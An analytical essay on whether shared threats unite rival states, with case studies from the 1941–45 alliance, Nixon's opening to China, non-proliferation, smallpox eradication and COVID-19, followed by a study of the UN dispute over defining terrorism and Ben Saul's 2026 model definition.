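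In *Does External Threat Bring the Nation Together?*, Sambanis and Lee (2025) found in experiments that an external threat made Americans identify more strongly with the nation, but mainly in the form of greater hostility to foreigners. The threat did little to increase affection for the nation. People also did not generally become less attached to their party, as long as they saw no conflict between being a good partisan and a good American. A threat may therefore make two parties hostile to the same foreigners without giving them much else in common.

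### Repression, invented enemies and people left outside

A foreign threat can also give a government a reason to suppress its opponents. *Domestic Political Consequences of International Rivalry* compared countries with and without long-running foreign rivals, whether or not they were fighting at the time. Countries with such rivals tended to have more domestic unrest, more challenges to the government, and governments that relied more on repression. A foreign threat may unite people who already support the government, while its opponents see a chance to challenge it. Evangelista (2025) linked war and militarisation in the United States to excessive executive power and to restrictions on who counts as part of the political community.

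Leaders may also exaggerate or provoke a threat because they benefit from the response. Wisman argues in *9/11, foreign threats, political legitimacy, and democratic social institutions* that people evolved to rally behind leaders in small groups, where everyone could see the danger for themselves and leaders had to be at the front of any response. Citizens of a modern state have to rely on their government's description of a distant threat, and their leaders seldom do the fighting.

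Barclay and Benard tested for this temptation in *Who Cries Wolf, and When?* (2013). Participants in a group game could pay to make a threat to the group look worse than it was. They paid more when they held a privileged position, and the players who cooperated least exaggerated most. The exaggeration led the others to cooperate more and compete less for the privileged position.

Diversionary conflict is conflict that a government starts abroad to distract from trouble at home. The standard example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in April 1982. Days after a large protest against the military government, crowds gathered in the same square in Buenos Aires to cheer the invasion. Argentina lost the war in June, and its president lost power within days. Weisel and Zultan cite research in which democratic leaders were also more likely to start a conflict when they faced unrest or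 a threat to their position. Scholars disagree about how common this is, partly because a leader who only wants public approval can often get it from a speech, and other states may avoid giving a troubled government an excuse to fight.

This is a particular problem for cooperation between rivals. When a government benefits at home from having an enemy, the most convincing enemy is often the rival it would need to work with.

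Even a real common enemy can make a group more hostile to the people it excludes. During the Second World War, the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. In 1943, it ended its ban on Chinese immigration, in place since 1882, because China was now an ally against Japan. The common enemy had improved the position of Chinese immigrants while making that of Japanese Americans much worse. The improvement was small, with a new quota of 105 people a year, because the government needed only to remove an embarrassment between allies.

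Cohesion inside a group can also make conflict with outsiders more likely. *Intergroup conflict*, a review covering humans and other animals, describes cooperation within groups as one factor that helps start and escalate fights between groups. Among chimpanzees, for example, grooming and sharing food before an encounter can strengthen the bonds that let them fight together.

### What applies to states

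The extra generosity found among war victims did not extend to people from a distant village in the same country, so it is unlikely to help two hostile governments cooperate. The greater willingness to punish free-riders would be more useful, but Gneezy and Fessler found it among people dealing with their own side. Rival states would have to agree on penalties in advance, and each would have to believe the other would accept them.

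The payoffs that make joint effort necessary apply more easily to governments. The boys at Robbers Cave didn't have to become friends before pulling the truck together, and two governments don't have to be friends to build their halves of a dike. Sherif's result also suggests that one shared task may not be enough to end the quarrels, since they came back after the early tasks. The experiment fits the view that a common enemy can make cooperation rational, but only if the problem needs both sides. One group could have stayed at the camp if the other had been able to move the truck alone.

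If people discount a warning because it comes from the other party's president, as the experiments on American parties suggest, they have even more reason to discount one from a hostile government. An assessment that each side's own experts can check might work better, but the two sides could agree about the danger and still disagree about what to do. In Myrick's experiment, the report from nonpartisan experts brought Democrats and Republicans closer on how dangerous China was but not on whether to use force.

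Unity at home could help or hinder a deal with a rival. It can make a public more willing to pay for a joint defence, which Schweller's divided states could not mount. But if that unity consists mostly of hostility to outsiders, as Sambanis and Lee found, much depends on whether the public sees the rival as a fellow victim or as part of the threat. An invader that attacks both countries can make it clear that the rival is a fellow victim, whereas a natural threat has no attacker, so people can still blame their existing rival.

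## When rival powers have cooperated against a third danger

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, giving the Soviet Union and Britain a common enemy, and by December the United States was at war with Germany too. The Soviet and Western governments still distrusted each other, and each side had reason to fear that the other would one day turn its wartime strength against it. Within three years of Germany's defeat, they were openly hostile again.

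### The alliance of 1941 to 1945

The three governments had faced the same danger for some time without allying. In August 1939, British and French officers went to Moscow to negotiate an alliance against Germany, but Poland would not let Soviet troops cross its territory, and Stalin made his pact with Hitler instead. As long as the Soviet Union could profit from Germany's conquests, it had an alternative to resisting them. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union removed that alternative, which made Niou and Zeigler's assumption that an ally can't join the enemy roughly true.

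The United States contributed supplies through its Lend-Lease programme. The Soviet Union became eligible on 7 November 1941, a month before the United States entered the war, according to the American Historical Association's *How Shall Lend-Lease Accounts Be Settled?* (1945). *The Strange Alliance*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, recounts that the first $1 billion of supplies was interest-free, with repayment over ten years after the war. The Soviet Union did most of the fighting on land. In January 1942, the American, British and Soviet governments promised not to make a separate peace.

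According to the historians Brune and Burns, Roosevelt treated the Soviet Union differently from his other allies by not expecting to check what it needed or how it used the equipment. The risk was limited because, with the German army deep inside its territory, the Soviet Union had little use for a tank except against Germany. The promise not to make a separate peace was harder to check. Stalin complained when British and American officials began talks with a new Italian government in 1943.

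Stalin's larger complaint was that his allies were slow to invade German-held France, which they did only in June 1944. To Moscow, the delay could look like buck-passing, with the West letting the German and Soviet armies wear each other down. Harry Truman, then a senator, had suggested something similar in June 1941, when he said the United States should help whichever side was losing.

The alliance held until Germany surrendered, and then the allies' contributions became a source of conflict. According to Not Even Past, a history site, the Soviet Union would have won in the east without Lend-Lease, but American aid helped the Red Army reach Eastern Europe before Western forces could. The Wilson Center's *U.S.-Soviet Relations during the Second World War* notes that Britain and the United States wanted free elections in the countries that had come under Soviet rule, but they could not enforce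 them without another war. The victors divided the gains largely by where each army had stopped, not by each ally's share of the arms, as in Niou and Zeigler's model.

### The American opening to China

China and the United States had fought each other in Korea, and the United States was still defending Taiwan, which China claimed. The South China Morning Post reported that an official Chinese publication counted five threats of nuclear attack against China, four of them from the United States. The fifth came from the Soviet Union in 1969, after border fighting that March. Chen and Wilson write in *All Under the Heaven Is Great Chaos* that the fighting brought the two communist powers to the brink of a general war.

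China turned to the United States, which had threatened it more often than the Soviet Union had. Four Chinese marshals advised Mao to "play the American card" against the Soviet Union, according to the National Security Archive (2004). The Wilson Center's summary of their report adds that they also warned that both powers might be trying to exploit China. The United States signalled that it opposed a Soviet strike. *Rapprochement with the United States* (2016) points out that the Americans were also preparing to leave Vietnam, so the American threat was receding while Soviet armies stood on the border. This fits Walt's balance-of-threat theory well, since proximity and current intentions counted for more than past conduct or total power.

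The American concessions began well before Richard Nixon's visit in February 1972. *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Vol. XVII, China, 1969-1972*, published by the State Department, lists many of them in its summary. Nixon limited spy flights over China, ended the naval patrol of the Taiwan Strait, and loosened restrictions on trade and travel. He told Premier Zhou Enlai that two-thirds of the American forces on Taiwan were there because of the war in Southeast Asia and could leave once the war was settled. The CIA also wound down its support for Tibetan guerrillas.

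China's main concession was to let the Taiwan issue wait. In a memoir quoted by the Nixon Foundation (2010), Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that putting off this issue was the basic theme of the trip. The Shanghai Communiqué, the joint statement of February 1972 (published by Teaching American History), did this by stating each side's position separately. China called Taiwan one of its provinces. The United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the strait considered Taiwan part of China, and said it did not challenge this view. The two governments opposed any other country's attempt to dominate the Asia-Pacific region, but also denied making any agreement directed at other states.

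The United States got little help from China with Vietnam. When it asked China to intervene to prevent the possible execution of American prisoners, China replied that its position was "total non-interference". Time's *Richard Nixon's Long March to Shanghai* observed that the United States had received "nothing very obvious in return".

Neither side had a formal way to check the other. China could see whether American ships and troops left, but much of the rest depended on information shared in confidence. Kissinger passed on details of Soviet military deployments and of American arms talks with Moscow, and told Nixon that keeping China informed gave it a further stake in the relationship. China had good reason to be careful with such information. By early 1971, according to the State Department's summary, the United States was trying to exaggerate the Soviet threat to encourage China to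 come closer. The well-informed government that De Jaegher and Hoyer describe has the same motive when it claims an enemy exists. The partners' opinion of each other hadn't improved much. On the eve of the trip, Kissinger told Nixon that over a historical period the Chinese were more dangerous than the Russians.

The arrangement lasted longer than the wartime alliance, partly because the Soviet threat did. The United States and China established full diplomatic relations in 1979, and after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 they had a large and growing trade to protect. A New York Times column that the Oman Observer reprinted as *US, China have a common foe. It's not the USSR* (2026) treats the 1972 summit as a model for joint action against global disorder, including malign uses of AI. But a summit would not deter criminals and terrorists, whereas in 1972 each country could help the other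 just by being on speaking terms, because this complicated Soviet planning.

### Keeping the bomb from others

The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated to stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, a danger they had helped create. In the 1950s, both gave up secrecy and began sharing nuclear technology with allies such as France and China, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019). They soon worked together to set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which applies safeguards to nuclear assistance. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. By then China had broken with Moscow, and in 1966 France left NATO's military command.

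The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits all other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, those members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear states will negotiate towards disarmament.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that this arrangement was partly a cartel. Each superpower would have liked the other to restrain its allies while its own allies were free to arm. If only one of them enforced the rule, it would weaken its own side and anger its allies while gaining nothing in return. By colluding, they could share the burden of enforcement, and neither could exploit the other's restraint. Coe and Vaynman attribute the superpowers' willingness to collude to the trouble that the first new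 nuclear powers had caused inside both alliances.

The cartel could not work by force alone. Suppose 20 states are able to build a bomb, making one of them comply takes 2 units of the superpowers' resources, and the superpowers are willing to use 10. They can coerce five states, so the other 15 have to comply by choice. A state is much more likely to comply if it expects the superpowers to stop its neighbours from building a bomb. Coercing a few states therefore makes the rest more willing to accept the bargain, which leaves few enough holdouts for the superpowers to coerce. If each superpower started to protect its own friends, more states would want a bomb, and stopping them would soon take more resources than the superpowers were willing to use.

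One example of this collusion came in 1977, when the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American reconnaissance found the site, Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and the test did not take place. Coe and Vaynman also found support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke it. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had doubted.

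The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), thinks Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the Soviet Union's growing nuclear strength, which forced both sides to look for stability in Europe. These explanations are compatible with collusion, but they make it look less like a response to a common danger. The Soviet Union may have cared much more about a West German bomb than about proliferation in general.

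Enforcement against nuclear proliferation also weakened when states cooperated against a more urgent enemy. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, the United States wanted Pakistan's help against them. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, said his government still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

The superpowers avoided a common obstacle to arms agreements in the Non-Proliferation Treaty because its inspections fell on other states. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that inspections thorough enough to prove that a state is keeping its word may also reveal enough to endanger it. Neither superpower had to open its arsenal to the other. The treaty outlived the Cold War, and there are nine nuclear-armed states today, far fewer than many people once expected. But the Quincy Institute's *Prospects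 and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition among the United States, Russia and China is eroding the cooperation that supported the treaty.

### Smallpox

Smallpox was a natural threat, and the two superpowers took a long time to act on it together. The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), rejected a global eradication campaign in 1953, according to the Center for Global Development. In 1958, the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed one and offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year. The disease was then killing about two million people a year. The Assembly agreed after intense diplomatic negotiations, according to *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020). For years, however, the programme had little money and almost no staff.

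CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from a Washington think tank, attributes part of the delay to rivalry. The United States saw the campaign as a Soviet project that would compete with its own malaria campaign. It changed its mind in the mid-1960s, although the disease had not become more threatening, because President Lyndon Johnson wanted to improve the country's image during the Vietnam War. From 1967, an American, Donald Henderson, led an intensified campaign at the WHO.

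The Soviet Union gave the smallpox campaign 1.4 billion doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979, more than 80% of what it needed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Preventing Disease*. The United States gave $32 million and more than 100 technical staff. From 1967 to 1979, the campaign cost about $23 million a year, or roughly $300 million in all. International donors paid $98 million of this, and the poorer countries where smallpox was still spreading paid $200 million, about two-thirds of the total, according to the Center for Global Development.

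Free-riding was a smaller problem than usual because the savings were so large. The United States had been spending $15 million to $20 million a year on controlling smallpox at home, so eradication repaid its $32 million contribution in about two years. At the same rate, its savings would have covered the entire campaign in 15 to 20 years. But eradication is a weakest-link problem, and it would have failed if the virus had survived in a single country, however much the United States spent. The threshold was exactly zero cases, so there was none of the uncertainty about the threshold that caused Barrett and Dannenberg's players to fail.

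Smallpox was also unusually easy to monitor. It infected only humans and left visible marks, so health workers could search for remaining cases. They kept searching for two years after the last natural case in 1977. Five countries, including both superpowers, wrote a common manual for making and testing the vaccine. When some Soviet doses proved ineffective, Henderson settled the matter quietly with Soviet officials. CSIS gives much of the credit to the WHO, which let both governments share the praise without ceding it to each other.

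These checks covered patients and vaccines but not military laboratories. While the Soviet Union worked with the United States to eradicate smallpox, it was secretly developing the virus as a weapon to use against its rival. That weapon became more dangerous once countries stopped vaccinating.

### COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 threatened every country too, and governments responded largely by protecting their own supplies. By April 2020, about 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of masks, medicines or other medical goods. When vaccines arrived, rich countries had already reserved most of the early doses, and Canada had deals for enough to vaccinate its population several times over. India, a major supplier to poorer countries, halted most vaccine exports in the spring of 2021 as its own cases soared. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines,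 had aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of that year, but did not reach its first billion until January 2022.

Vaccine supply explains much of the difference from smallpox. The Soviet Union could make more smallpox vaccine than it needed, whereas in early 2021 a dose sent abroad usually meant somebody at home waited longer. A vaccinated population was also much safer even if the virus kept spreading elsewhere, so its safety did not depend entirely on the weakest country's efforts. Each government therefore had a reason to hoard, although hoarding probably prolonged the pandemic for all of them.

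Rivalry made this worse. As CSIS recounts, WHO staff tried to get more information about cases from a reluctant China while staying on good terms with it. The United States accused the WHO of favouring China and temporarily stopped funding it, then formally left the organisation in January 2026.

The other members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it still cannot open for signature because they have not finished its annex on sharing pathogens. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make about 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO in a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. The members still have to agree in the annex who must do this and what they get in return.

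Developed countries want quick access to samples and genetic data and have resisted making every user sign an enforceable contract, according to the Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*. Developing countries fear handing over the data without a guarantee of vaccines. Their fear is reasonable, because a country can't take back a virus's genetic sequence if the vaccines never come. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 for this reason, and the WHO's members later agreed to exchange samples for vaccines, but only for pandemic influenza.

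African governments have proposed that samples and data stay under the control of the country or region they come from. Cullinan (2026) explains in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that manufacturers would get access by signing an agreement with that country or region and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. Pakistan's delegate told the same meeting that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back".

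The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without an annex. Members had already missed their original deadline of May 2026 and now aim to finish by May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). They plan three more rounds between January and March, Boursorama reported in *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). The main dispute is between rich and poor countries rather than between the United States and China. But because the United States is outside the WHO, even a finished agreement would not bring both powers under the same rules.

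### How the cases compare

| Case | Danger | What each side gave up | How they checked | What ended or sustained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alliance of 1941–45** | Germany | US: supplies; Soviet Union: most of the fighting on land | Events at the front; no audit of supplies | Ended after Germany's defeat |
| **Opening to China** | Soviet Union | US: patrols, some forces on Taiwan, secrets; China: an early settlement over Taiwan | Visible withdrawals; little else | Soviet threat, then trade |
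| **Non-proliferation** | New nuclear states | Superpowers: freedom to arm allies; others: the bomb | IAEA inspections of non-nuclear states; intelligence | Continues, but great-power rivalry is eroding it |
| **Smallpox** | A virus | US: money and staff; Soviet Union: vaccine; affected countries: two-thirds of the cost | Vaccine tests; searches for cases | Ended in success |
| **COVID-19** | A virus | Much less than the danger called for | No binding rules on sharing vaccines | Export bans and hoarding; talks continue |

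Rivals cooperated successfully against smallpox but not against COVID-19. Both were natural threats, so whether a danger chooses its targets does not separate the successes from the failure. None of the successes required one rival to let the other inspect its most important weapons. The partners could see the results for themselves, did without checks, or sent inspectors to third countries. An agreement that required each rival to open its own most sensitive programmes would face a difficulty that these cases mostly avoided.

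The successes are also the cases people remember, and most have a less famous counterpart that failed. The talks of August 1939 failed even though they involved the same enemy as the alliance of 1941. China and the Soviet Union both supported North Vietnam against the United States in the 1960s, but Mao refused to take joint action with Moscow, and by 1969 the two were fighting each other. The American-backed campaign against malaria failed, and CSIS counts smallpox as the only success in seven attempts to eradicate a human disease. The opening to China could easily have failed too. China called off talks in Warsaw in 1969, and again in 1970 after the United States invaded Cambodia. If the secret contacts through Pakistan had failed as well, few people would now cite Nixon and Mao as proof that a common enemy unites rivals.

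Radziszewski and Berkowitz, in *Managing Conflict Between International Rivals*, studied what rivals did after military disputes between 1966 and 1999. They counted a year as one of accommodation if friendly gestures outnumbered hostile ones. Accommodation lasted a year in half of the cases and five years in only a fifth. It was more likely to last when a state had several rivals at once, as China did in 1969, and less likely when a state was in political or economic crisis. Joint action as demanding as the wartime alliance or the smallpox campaign is presumably rarer still, since it takes much more than friendly gestures.

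## Why states and cultures disagree about who is a harmful actor

The rivals who fought Germany or smallpox together agreed on what they were fighting, but states often disagree about who is a harmful actor because one state's enemy may be another's ally. In October 1934, an assassin killed King Alexander of Yugoslavia in Marseille. France asked Italy to hand over two exiled Croatian leaders whom it suspected of planning the murder. Italy had sheltered their movement as a way to weaken Yugoslavia, and an Italian court refused the request because it considered the crime political. In response, the League of Nations drew up a convention against terrorism. Twenty-four states signed it, but only India ratified it, and it never took effect.

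A harmful actor is a person, group or state that others treat as a legitimate target of joint restraint or punishment. Terrorism is the most useful case to study because nearly every government condemns it, yet they can't agree on whom the word covers.

### What a label is worth

Calling someone a terrorist can oblige other states to freeze that person's money or hand over suspects, and some governments treat the label as grounds for using force. *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights* (Fuhrer, 2026) describes a debate in the UN Human Rights Council in March 2026 where all of these consequences came up. Campaign groups said that American strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs had killed more than 150 people in the name of fighting "narco-terrorism". Venezuela complained that accusations about criminal gangs had been a pretext for the military attack that seized its president.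 Cuba asked again to come off the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, which it blames for severe economic damage.

Each state therefore wants the definition to include its enemies and exclude its friends. Suppose states A and B are negotiating a treaty against terrorist groups, and both fear several of the same groups. Another group fights A with B's support. A treaty that covers this group is worth 6 a year to A and 1 to B. Exempting the group reverses these values, and having no treaty is worth 0 to both. Each state would rather sign the other's treaty than have none, and they disagree only about which one to sign, so this is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt.

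Suppose A holds out for a year in case B gives in. A loses the 1 it could have had that year, but if B gives in, A gets 5 more in every year that follows. If the treaty would then last 20 years, A should wait if it sees more than a 1% chance that B will give in. If the treaty would last only one year, the chance would have to be above 20%. B can reason the same way, so both may wait decades for a treaty that would help them both. The political scientist James Fearon made the general point in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that the longer an agreement is likely to last, the more reason each side has to hold out for better terms. States lose even less by waiting when they already have treaties on specific acts such as hijacking.

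### The draft convention

The General Assembly put terrorism on its agenda in 1972 under a 58-word title that covered both measures against terrorism and a study of its roots in "misery, frustration, grievance and despair". In 1991 it shortened the title to *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*, which the United Nations still uses. India proposed a comprehensive convention in 1996, and governments have been negotiating a draft since 2000.

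States have largely accepted the draft's description of the offence. A person commits it by unlawfully and intentionally causing death, serious injury or serious damage in order to intimidate a population or compel a government or international organisation to do something. States disagree about who should be exempt, and that dispute has two parts.

One disagreement concerns people who fight a foreign occupation. In 2002, the coordinator of negotiations on a terrorism convention proposed to exempt "the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict" as long as the law of war governs them. The Organization of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), a group of 57 states, wanted to replace "armed forces" with "the parties" and to add "including in situations of foreign occupation". On a narrow reading, "armed forces" leaves out irregular fighters, such as Palestinian armed groups, while "the parties"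 includes them. With the OIC's wording, killing civilians in such a conflict would still be a war crime, but states could not treat it as terrorism under the convention.

The other part concerns what soldiers do on official duty outside an armed conflict. The coordinator's text exempts this "inasmuch as" other rules of international law govern it. Some rule governs almost everything a soldier does, so nearly all of it is exempt. The OIC's text exempts official acts only if they are "in conformity with international law", so an unlawful operation abroad could count as terrorism. States that often send forces abroad have reason to prefer the coordinator's version.

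Pieris (2024), in *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*, reported on the draft convention as chair of the working group responsible for finishing it. The group was still considering a 2013 text that lacks article 3, which covers exemptions. Rival proposals for that article are in an annex. Delegates repeated that terrorism was different from a people's struggle for self-determination, and that the convention should neither justify crimes nor affect military forces.

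Pieris also suggested a definition that drew on Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The protocol treats wars against colonial rule, foreign occupation and racist regimes as international conflicts. Organised fighters in such wars can therefore count as armed forces, but they must not attack civilians. Such a definition would give each side part of what it wants. However, the United States, Israel and India have never joined the protocol, so they are unlikely to accept it as a basis for deciding who is a terrorist.

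The working group met twice more in autumn 2025. According to the United Nations summary of that session, some delegates said that postponing the negotiations indefinitely was unjustified, while others thought that opening a conference to negotiate a convention might be premature because states still disagreed on key concepts. The committee then decided without a vote to recommend another working group for the following year.

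Delegates do not appear to have made progress on the draft in the autumn 2026 session. They debated terrorism at six meetings between 5 and 7 October, but by early November the United Nations had published neither a new text nor a report of an agreement. India again asked for early adoption. The New Indian Express's *India pushes early adoption of anti-terror convention, seeks accountability for Pahalgam attack* (2026) quotes India's delegate as rejecting any distinction between "good" and "bad" terrorism.

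### An order to punish terrorism, without a definition

While the treaty talks stalled, the Security Council found a quicker way to bind every state. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it unanimously adopted resolution 1373. The Council ordered all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny terrorists safe haven, and treat terrorist acts as serious crimes in their own law. It also called on states not to refuse extradition because of a claim of political motivation, like the one that had protected the Marseille suspects, and it set up a committee to review each state's progress.

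The Council didn't define terrorism in the resolution. Leaving out the definition probably let the members agree within days, since any wording would have reopened the dispute over occupation and armies. But states now had to punish something that each could define for itself. In 2004, the Council described in resolution 1566 the kind of acts it meant, such as killing civilians or taking hostages to spread terror or compel a government, but it didn't require states to adopt this description as their definition.

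As a result, governments cooperated a great deal on paper against an enemy that each could choose for itself. In *Defining Terrorism to Respect and Protect Human Rights*, Tlhacoane (2026) explains that vague definitions lead to abuse outside criminal trials too, including through police and intelligence powers, financial sanctions and immigration law. A government with a broad definition can therefore use it against people without convicting them.

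### The vote of July 2026

The General Assembly has had its own non-binding Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy since 2006. It adopted every review of the strategy by consensus until July 2026, when the United States called for a vote on the ninth. The review passed by 140 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*.

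The vote is weak evidence of a dispute over who is a terrorist. The American delegate called the text "bloated, outdated" and objected to references to gender, diversity programmes and the UN's development goals. Israel also found it outdated and repetitive, and Argentina said it wanted to draw attention to the review's importance. None of these objections concerned the definition of terrorism, and the text called on states to make every effort to conclude the convention. The text changed little from the 2023 review. Algeria complained that terrorists would not stand still in the meantime, while Russia said it had asked for this kind of technical update.

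In their speeches, delegates also disagreed about who counts as a terrorist. The OIC regretted that the review left out its proposal to condemn violence against Muslims by racist and extreme right-wing groups. Ukraine accused Russia of "a massive campaign of terror" against civilians. Russia replied with a list of Ukrainian attacks and said its own forces struck only military and industrial targets. Vietnam counted exiled opponents of its government among the terrorist threats it faced, according to a United Nations transcript of the debate. Iran's delegate called Israel a "terrorist regime" and, in the same speech, objected to "accusing official forces of sovereign states of terrorism". The United States has listed Iran's Revolutionary Guard as a terrorist organisation since 2019.

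Kimari, Alexion and Homstad (2026) criticize the review for a different reason in *What's Next After UN Counterterrorism Review Failed to Deliver Reform*, arguing that it again left human rights protections weak and the UN's large counter-terrorism system unchecked. Earlier reviews had also failed to solve this problem, even when states still reached consensus.

### Saul's narrower definition

Ben Saul, an Australian professor of international law, is the UN's independent expert on human rights and counter-terrorism. In a report to the Human Rights Council published in January 2026 (A/HRC/61/52), he proposed a model definition that states could adopt without waiting for a treaty. As Tlhacoane reproduces it, an act is terrorism only if it meets all of these conditions:

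- It is a serious crime that intentionally causes death, serious bodily injury or hostage-taking.
- Its purpose is to provoke terror in the public or a group of people, or to unduly compel a government or an international organisation.
- It is meant to advance a political or ideological aim, and this aim is a substantial one.
- It intentionally causes serious damage to a country or an international organisation.

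Saul would leave out mental harm, and property damage unless it is a direct means of killing or injuring people. He would not mention religious motives, because he thinks singling them out stigmatises believers more than it helps to condemn the crime.

He also lists five exemptions. Four cover protest and strikes that do not intentionally kill or seriously injure anyone, acts in armed conflict that follow the law of war, impartial humanitarian work, and official acts of a state's military that follow international law. The fifth covers acts intended to establish or restore democracy, constitutional government or the rule of law, or to protect human rights.

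On military forces, Saul's wording is close to the OIC's. On armed conflict, it differs from both drafts, because he exempts conduct that obeys the law of war instead of all conduct that this law governs. Leaving aside his fifth exemption, and assuming that each act is meant to terrorise or compel and meets the other conditions, the three texts give these results:

| Act | Coordinator's text | OIC's text | Saul's definition |
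|---|---|---|---|
| **Irregular fighters attack soldiers occupying their land** | Terrorism, unless they count as armed forces | Exempt | Exempt if the attack obeys the law of war |
| **The same fighters bomb a market** | Terrorism, unless they count as armed forces | Exempt, but a war crime | Terrorism |
| **An army deliberately bombs a market in wartime** | Exempt, but a war crime | Exempt, but a war crime | Terrorism |
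| **Soldiers unlawfully kill civilians abroad in peacetime** | Exempt | Terrorism | Terrorism |

Saul's definition is the only one of the three that counts both market bombings as terrorism. That probably makes it the hardest for governments to accept, since every state that has an army or supports an armed movement would give something up.

The fifth exemption would be harder to apply fairly. Rebels usually say they are fighting for freedom or human rights, and so do many officers who seize power. In Tlhacoane's version, the exemption depends on an act's intended goal, not on whether it spares civilians. A court that believed a bomber's account of his aims might have to exempt him, which would bring back the distinction between good and bad terrorists that India objects to.

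### Evidence of abuse, and the replies of states

Saul said that governments have misused terrorism laws against journalists, political opponents, minorities, indigenous people, aid workers, judges and lawyers, among others. The Cairo Institute for Human Rights Studies' *Vague definitions of terrorism used to suppress peaceful opposition and undermine rights* (2026) adds that Saul's predecessors had also identified vague definitions as one of the most common causes of abuse over two decades. Another group told the Council that Tunisia had used its counter-terrorism law to arrest and prosecute political opponents. These sources establish that the abuse is widespread, but they don't show how much of it a better definition would prevent, since a government that wants to jail a critic can usually bring a different charge.

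Most states that replied to Saul in March welcomed a precise definition of terrorism and then described how it should treat their own enemies. The OIC wanted it to exclude the legitimate struggle of people under occupation. Algeria recalled that others had once called its independence movement terrorist. Palestine asked Saul to consider settler violence, and he agreed that some of it could qualify. Ukraine welcomed the core of the definition and said that Russia's attacks on civilians fitted it. Iran said the same about the attacks on its territory that killed its supreme leader and, by its count, nearly 200 children at a school in Minab.

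The European Union shared Saul's concern about vague laws but said that its own definition respected human rights. Côte d'Ivoire, which Saul had visited and praised, defended its law by saying that experts from the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, had helped draft it and confirmed that it met international standards. This is a reasonable answer about financing, but because the task force deals mainly with money, its approval is weaker evidence that the law protects dissent.

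Saul told Venezuela that states should keep organised crime out of their definitions of terrorism, and that even real terrorism could not justify aggression against another state. In *We must ensure human rights are mainstreamed throughout all counter-terrorism programming* (Baro, 2026), he made a similar point about the American boat strikes, comparing them to killing an alleged drug dealer on the streets of Washington.

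### Would a shared definition help?

India argues most strongly for a UN convention on terrorism. Its ambassador told the Assembly in July that the lack of an agreed legal framework "continues to hobble collective action against terrorism". According to DNA India's *India calls out double standards on terror at UN*, he said the convention was vital to deny terrorists and their sponsors safe havens, money and arms. Mexico called for an agreed definition to overcome "legal vagueness and fragmentation". *UAE urges renewed push for UN convention to combat terrorism* (Ciric, 2025) reports that the United Arab Emirates also warned of gaps in the existing treaties. Russia put more stress on consistency and asked the UN to judge all terrorism without political selectivity.

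Tlhacoane notes that the 19 existing UN instruments do not cover every method and target. A treaty on bombs or hijacked aircraft, for example, does not obviously cover a gunman in a shopping street. National laws already make murder a crime, but without an offence that states have agreed on, a state that sympathises with the killer may find it easier to treat his crime as political and refuse to extradite him.

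But a definition of terrorism would not settle India's main dispute, which is with Pakistan. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed a group linked to Pakistan and struck what it called terrorist bases there. Pakistan, then a member of the UN Security Council, joined a statement condemning the killings as terrorism, but its foreign minister later said he had kept the suspected group's name out of it. The two governments agreed that the attack was terrorism but disagreed about who had carried it out and whether Pakistan was behind them. A convention would help India only if somebody could establish those facts in a way that Pakistan had to accept.

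Campaigners fear that a broad convention would help repression spread across borders. Alkarama, a human rights group, told Saul that counter-terrorism cooperation already spreads abusive practices from one state to another, and that dissidents who seek asylum abroad risk being sent back to face torture. Courts can often refuse to extradite a critic because what he did is not a crime in their country. That protection would be weaker if every state had to adopt the same broad offence.

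India wants a shared definition of terrorism to stop other governments from sheltering terrorists, while Saul wants one to limit what governments can do in the name of fighting terrorism. A narrow definition could serve both purposes, but only if states treated it as the limit of what they may punish as terrorism. Many would probably treat it as a minimum and keep their broader laws.

Some groups at the March debate argued that a better definition of terrorism could not fix laws designed to avoid fair trials, and wanted states to dismantle the system built after 2001 instead. But a narrow definition could do more than these groups suggest for a journalist facing a terrorism charge before an independent judge. Their argument is stronger for countries where judges aren't independent, and for missile strikes, which involve no judge.

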